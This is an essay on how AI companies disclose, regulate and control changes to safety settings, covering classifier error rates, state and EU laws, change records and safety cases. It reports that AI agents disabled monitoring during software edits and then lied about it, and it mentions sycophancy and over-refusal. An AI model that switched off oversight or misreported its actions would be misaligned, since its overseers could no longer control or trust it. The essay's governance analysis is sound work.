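AI companies already publish parts of such a history. Leading models come with a system card, and some cards now include a changelog. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained six entries in its first month, and Anthropic added a changelog to the card for Claude Fable 5 two days after launch. Most entries concern the document itself. For example, OpenAI corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and Anthropic switched to American spelling. But one of Anthropic's entries publicly records a change to a safety setting. It notes that the card had earlier described the first version of the safeguard against frontier AI development, a hidden version that the company dropped after a day.

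Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four dated versions of the company's safety framework, from May 2024 to April 2026. The dates show when the framework changed, but not whether anyone moved a threshold between versions.

### What companies publish now

Few companies publish the hyperparameters they use in training. The training section of the Astra card describes reinforcement learning in general terms and gives no KL coefficient or reward weights. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have sometimes disclosed more. DeepSeek, for example, published the KL coefficient for R1.

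Companies publish more about filters, but in different forms. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, gives test scores for an open-weight safety classifier. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure for how often Fable 5 handed work to an older model.

| Document | Setting | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
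| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | KL coefficient and reward weights | Nothing in the section on training |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Refusal training for biology | Rates of unsafe answers and of needless refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Thresholds of the monitor for misaligned behaviour | The word "conservative" |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | Cybersecurity classifiers | 100% recall on the company's test |
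| Anthropic, quoted by Interconnects | Fable 5's filters | No fallback in over 95% of sessions |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard report | Open-weight safety classifier | F1 scores of 79% to 83% |
| DeepSeek, R1 paper | KL coefficient | 0.001 |

Outsiders can't check a word like "conservative", and even the precise-looking F1 score hides what matters most. It combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

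F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful prompts. One classifier flags 67 of them and nothing else, while another flags all 100 along with 50 harmless prompts. Both have an F1 of about 80%, even though the first misses a third of the harmful prompts.

The Astra card's biology results are much more useful because they give both kinds of error for three successive models. These figures are for the models alone, without the surrounding filters.

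| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests with an unsafe answer | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use requests with an unsafe answer | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmless requests needlessly refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, needless refusals fell by 87% and unsafe answers became more common in both categories, as happens when safety settings are loosened. Astra was then much stricter than GPT-5.6 and refused somewhat more harmless requests. But it did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so OpenAI had also improved the trade-off between needless refusals and unsafe answers.

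The table gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If each rate came from 400 prompts, the rise from 4.2% to 5.7% would mean six more unsafe answers, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 prompts, the rise would be hard to dismiss as chance. The fall in needless refusals would be clear in either case. OpenAI gives margins of error for its jailbreak tests in the same card, so it could add them to this table.

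A second test in the card shows how much the results depend on the prompts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Both tests show that OpenAI had tightened the system, but SecureBio's figures imply a miss rate of 17.1%, far higher than in OpenAI's own test. Some of those misses may have been fairly harmless answers.

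The card also shows that a company can disclose roughly what a setting permits and where it stops without revealing how it works or telling attackers much about how to get past it. Daybreak Blue is a setting for vetted cybersecurity defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a working demonstration of an attack with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

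Independent testers can fill some of the gaps, but their results can quickly become outdated. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test on harmless academic questions, notes that its rates apply only to the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

### What the rules require, and who sees the answers

Few of the new AI laws deal with safety settings directly. The new laws require companies to give information to the public, regulators and auditors, and the public generally gets the least detail.

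California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. None of these provisions specifically requires a company to publish a cost limit, a KL coefficient or a threshold.

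SB 53's duties apply to frameworks and models, so they may not cover a change to a separate filter. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August without changing the model, and the law probably did not require a report, even though the change was large. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. That promise covers ordinary behaviour too, but it is voluntary.

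SB 53 may encourage vague commitments. If a company's framework caps its filters' miss rate at 2%, the state can fine the company for exceeding that rate, but a promise of "appropriate" filters is much harder to break. Dwork and colleagues expected firms to avoid precise privacy promises for the same reason.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports can expose a bad setting, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

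Regulators can see more than the public, especially in Europe. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A penalty weight or KL coefficient is arguably such a parameter, but a threshold in a separate classifier is less clearly covered. A company might also satisfy the rule with only a general description.

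Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, including the model's safeguards. They must update the report if they have reason to think that their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Loosening a safety setting by a large amount could require an update, though the company first judges whether it does. The company publishes at most a summary of the report, and can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards if disclosed.

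Companies increasingly use the same documents to comply with both systems. CIO Dive reported, for example, that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework responds to both the California law and the EU code. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full versions for five years. An investigator could therefore later recover a threshold missing from the published version, as long as the company recorded it in the full one.

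Auditors could see the most, because they can inspect a company's systems under a duty of confidentiality. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028.

The White House accord of September 2026 could bring auditors in sooner. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary for now (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of it as "police yourselves". Open Magazine reports that the administration was considering binding rules.

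Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. If the standards don't mention changes to safety settings, an auditor could approve a company's controls without examining any of its safety thresholds.

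Financial auditors already do this kind of check. When they rely on a company's accounting software, they commonly check that each change was tested and was approved by someone other than the programmer, usually by looking at a sample of changes. If one in ten changes to an AI company's safety settings lacked a proper record, a random sample of 30 changes would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The auditor would need to draw the sample from logs of what the live system ran, because unrecorded changes would be missing from a file of change records.

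### How to control a change

The chemical industry learned to control changes after serious accidents. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Workers had removed a leaking reactor and installed a temporary pipe to bypass it, but nobody had properly calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it. The plant kept producing for about two months before the pipe failed, much as a chatbot with a loosened filter keeps answering questions.

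The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard now requires a written procedure before any significant change at a plant that handles large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The procedure must address five things:

- the technical reason for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any new operating instructions
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

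Managers must also inform and train the affected staff before the changed process starts. Uber's teams, by one engineer's account, often lacked that information.

The US Food and Drug Administration faces a problem closer to that of AI models, because developers often want to retrain medical software after approval. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a company can get future changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their risks and benefits, including their combined effect. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and each change meets the criteria.

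An AI developer could start by setting a limit on a measured harm, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses, before anyone sees the results for a proposed change. If a team sees a miss rate of 2.8% first, it can easily persuade itself that 3% was always acceptable. Chemical plants similarly document safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure.

Someone outside the team that wants the change should own that limit. A product manager whose bonus depends on usage has a reason to raise it, as Facebook's experience with sessions suggests. The owner also needs the authority to refuse a change, because a safety adviser offers very little protection if managers can overrule them without explanation.

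The team then opens a change record before changing the setting. Chemical plants don't need a full review for a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for another that meets the same specification. An AI developer could use the same exemption but would have to define it carefully. A new reward model may fit the old code and still weaken a fixed penalty, so the record has to cover anything that changes a setting's effective strength. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied about it* reported that AI agents have switched off monitoring while editing software, so companies also need to record the changes their agents make.

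*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a living document that states what a system optimises, how its reward works, which failures the designers expect, and which measures they watch without optimising. It would also list the events that require an update and log past changes. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot.

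Such a report could have helped with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had to add an entry for the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even if it left the existing reward weights unchanged. If the report had listed sycophancy as an expected failure, OpenAI would also have had to explain in the entry how it had tested for it. The sample reports show that researchers can fill in the form, but they are weaker evidence that a company under deadline pressure would do it well.

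Next, the team runs a safety test on the old and new versions, using the same prompts for both and none that anyone has used for tuning. It measures both misses and false positives. If the team tests several candidates, the test has to be stricter.

The owner of the limit then approves or rejects the change. Large decisions may need more people. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a board committee oversees company leaders' decisions about safeguards. That would be too slow for every adjustment to a filter. A plan like the ones the FDA reviews for medical companies could allow small changes within a range agreed in advance and require higher approval only for larger ones. But an AI company without a regulator would mostly be approving its own plan.

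Finally, the record includes what reversing the change would require and how quickly someone could do it. The old setting should stay available so that reversing a change takes less than the day it took with GPT-4o.

Emergency rules should differ for tightening and loosening safety settings. If someone discovers a jailbreak on a Friday night, the company should be able to tighten a filter at once and complete the change record on Monday. It should still test the stricter setting afterwards, because a hurried fix can block a lot of legitimate work. A request to loosen a filter can nearly always wait until the company has tested the change.

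### A worked change record

Suppose a company's biology classifier blocks any question that scores above 0.50 for danger. Doctors and students complain, so the product team asks to raise the threshold to 0.60. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Raise the biology threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 (looser) |
| Reason | Complaints from doctors and students about blocked questions |
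| Limit, fixed on 2 March | The top of the 95% interval for misses must not exceed 3% |
| Owner of the limit | Safety team, which does not report to the product team |
| Test, 16 March | 2,000 dangerous and 10,000 harmless prompts, none used before |
| Misses at 0.50 | 24, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.8%) |
| Misses at 0.60 | 44, or 2.2% (1.6% to 2.9%) |
| False positives at 0.50 | 620, or 6.2% (5.7% to 6.7%) |
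| False positives at 0.60 | 210, or 2.1% (1.8% to 2.4%) |
| Misses at the original threshold, 0.40 | 18, or 0.9% (0.5% to 1.4%) |
| Other changes in this release | None |
| Decision | Head of safety approves for 90 days |
| Reversal | Return to 0.50 after more than 60 misses in a monthly test of 2,000 new prompts, or after any confirmed serious miss |

The 95% intervals show how far the true rates could plausibly be from the measured ones. The new setting barely passes. If the limit had applied to the measured rate alone, the team could have let through 60 dangerous prompts instead of 44.

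Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 clearly loosened the filter. The intervals for misses overlap slightly, but the increase is not just noise. Both thresholds use the same classifier on the same prompts, so every request that got through at 0.50 also gets through at 0.60. The change added 20 misses and removed none, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

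Both error rates together show the tradeoff that whoever approves the change is accepting. If 100 in a million biology questions are dangerous, the new threshold lets through about one more dangerous request and about 41,000 more harmless ones per million questions. That tradeoff might be sensible for basic questions about poisonous plants but reckless for questions about making a virus more contagious, so a good record would also break down the missed dangerous requests by subject.

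The row for the original threshold shows gradual drift. Misses have risen 2.4-fold since the filter's release, although the latest step alone didn't quite double them. Another step that added 20 misses would bring the rate to 3.2% and exceed the limit.

The reversal rule is also testable. If the true miss rate on new prompts stays at 2.2%, a monthly test has about a 1% chance of triggering a reversal by accident. If attackers learn new disguises and the testers include them, raising the miss rate to 4%, the test will trigger a reversal about 99% of the time. The test can't detect disguises that the testers don't know about, so the rule also covers confirmed misses in real use.

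### OpenAI's safety cases and review gates

A change record covers one decision, while a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work toward, because each new level of AI capability makes a rigorous argument harder.

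In October, TechSpot reported that OpenAI was working toward requiring a valid safety case for every category of workload. Each safety case would specify how the company must monitor that kind of work, and any job without a valid one would stop automatically.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI had already used similar gates for GPT-6 Astra. Alignment tests could block the model from internal use, and staff at first had only restricted access to it as a coding agent. The company also paused workloads that did not meet the new requirements.

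Gates like these address one of the failures in the GPT-4o launch, when a few testers' unease was not enough to stop the release. But a review at each stage can't catch a threshold that someone changes between reviews. A safety case could catch the change if it listed the settings it relied on. For example, the case might include the claim that a monitor stops 95% of dangerous actions at its current threshold. If someone raised the threshold, the evidence would no longer support that claim, and the job would have to stop until someone retested the monitor. If the case included only the claim that a monitor was running, someone could raise the threshold a long way without affecting the argument.

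### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The strongest argument against publishing safety settings is that attackers would read them too. OpenAI withheld its full safeguards report on Astra partly for this reason, and its own testing gives the argument some support. Many of the company's internal testers could see the model's reasoning and the private rules behind its safeguards, which OpenAI says made jailbreaks easier to find.

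A filter's rules and the reasoning behind them would help an attacker much more than the threshold alone. Knowing that a filter blocks scores above 0.60 is of little use to attackers who can't see how their own questions score. Attackers can also learn a lot by trial and error. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Anthropic's API began returning machine-readable refusal codes in June 2026. Those codes help honest developers handle refusals, but attackers could also use them to see which attempts a filter caught.

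A company can publish overall miss and false-positive rates while keeping thresholds and rules private. Detailed breakdowns are riskier, since attackers would know where to start if a table showed that a filter misses most questions about one toxin. The company could share those breakdowns with auditors instead. OpenAI has already told outside jailbreak testers which stage of its safeguards blocked each attempt, so confidential access to sensitive details is practical.

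Confidential review can't fully replace publication. The outcry over Anthropic's hidden safeguard began with a statement on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An auditor checking whether the company followed its own rules might well have approved the safeguard.

### Whether the numbers mislead

Critics can also object that published error rates will confuse more people than they inform. Fable 5's early figures are an example. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded them on about 8% of its tasks. A second firm, Vals AI, found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All of these figures could be accurate because they count different things, so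 a company and its critics could each quote the one that suits them.

Refusals can also distort capability scores. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 90.0% when it counted them as right. The higher figure is a cautious upper bound for judging danger, but it is a poor measure of how many questions the model could answer. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores probably result from counting refusals as right, and OpenAI attributes most of the jumps to safety training.

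Companies should state what each rate counts, how many prompts it came from, and how the previous version did on the same prompts. Publishing less wouldn't solve this problem, because companies would still choose which favourable figures to announce. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its cards, because its policies, graders and tests keep changing, so readers need results for both versions on the same prompts. Vals AI dealt with the refusal problem by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with the fallback model's answers and one with refusals counted as failures.

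Companies also start optimizing for rates once people use those rates to rank them, so independent testers would have to replace their prompts regularly, as developers should in their internal tests.

### When records become a ritual

Safety records can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was a document meant to identify hazards like the one that destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the document was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as paperwork.

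AI companies could easily make the same mistake. An engineer who has to fill in 12 fields before changing a threshold by 0.01 will soon start copying the last record. System cards can also be long and candid without explaining a decision. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that readers should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, a safeguard and the remaining risk. When they can't, he writes, they get "a summary of institutional judgement".

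Exempting trivial changes would help, provided someone checks that many small ones don't add up to a large one. Auditors should rerun some of the safety tests instead of only reading the forms. In the worked example, they could run the same 12,000 prompts through the classifier and check whether they get 44 misses and 210 false positives. They could also count how many proposals the safety team had rejected or reversed. If the team had approved 200 looser settings in a row, an auditor would have reason to retest several of them, even though all 200 proposals might have been good.
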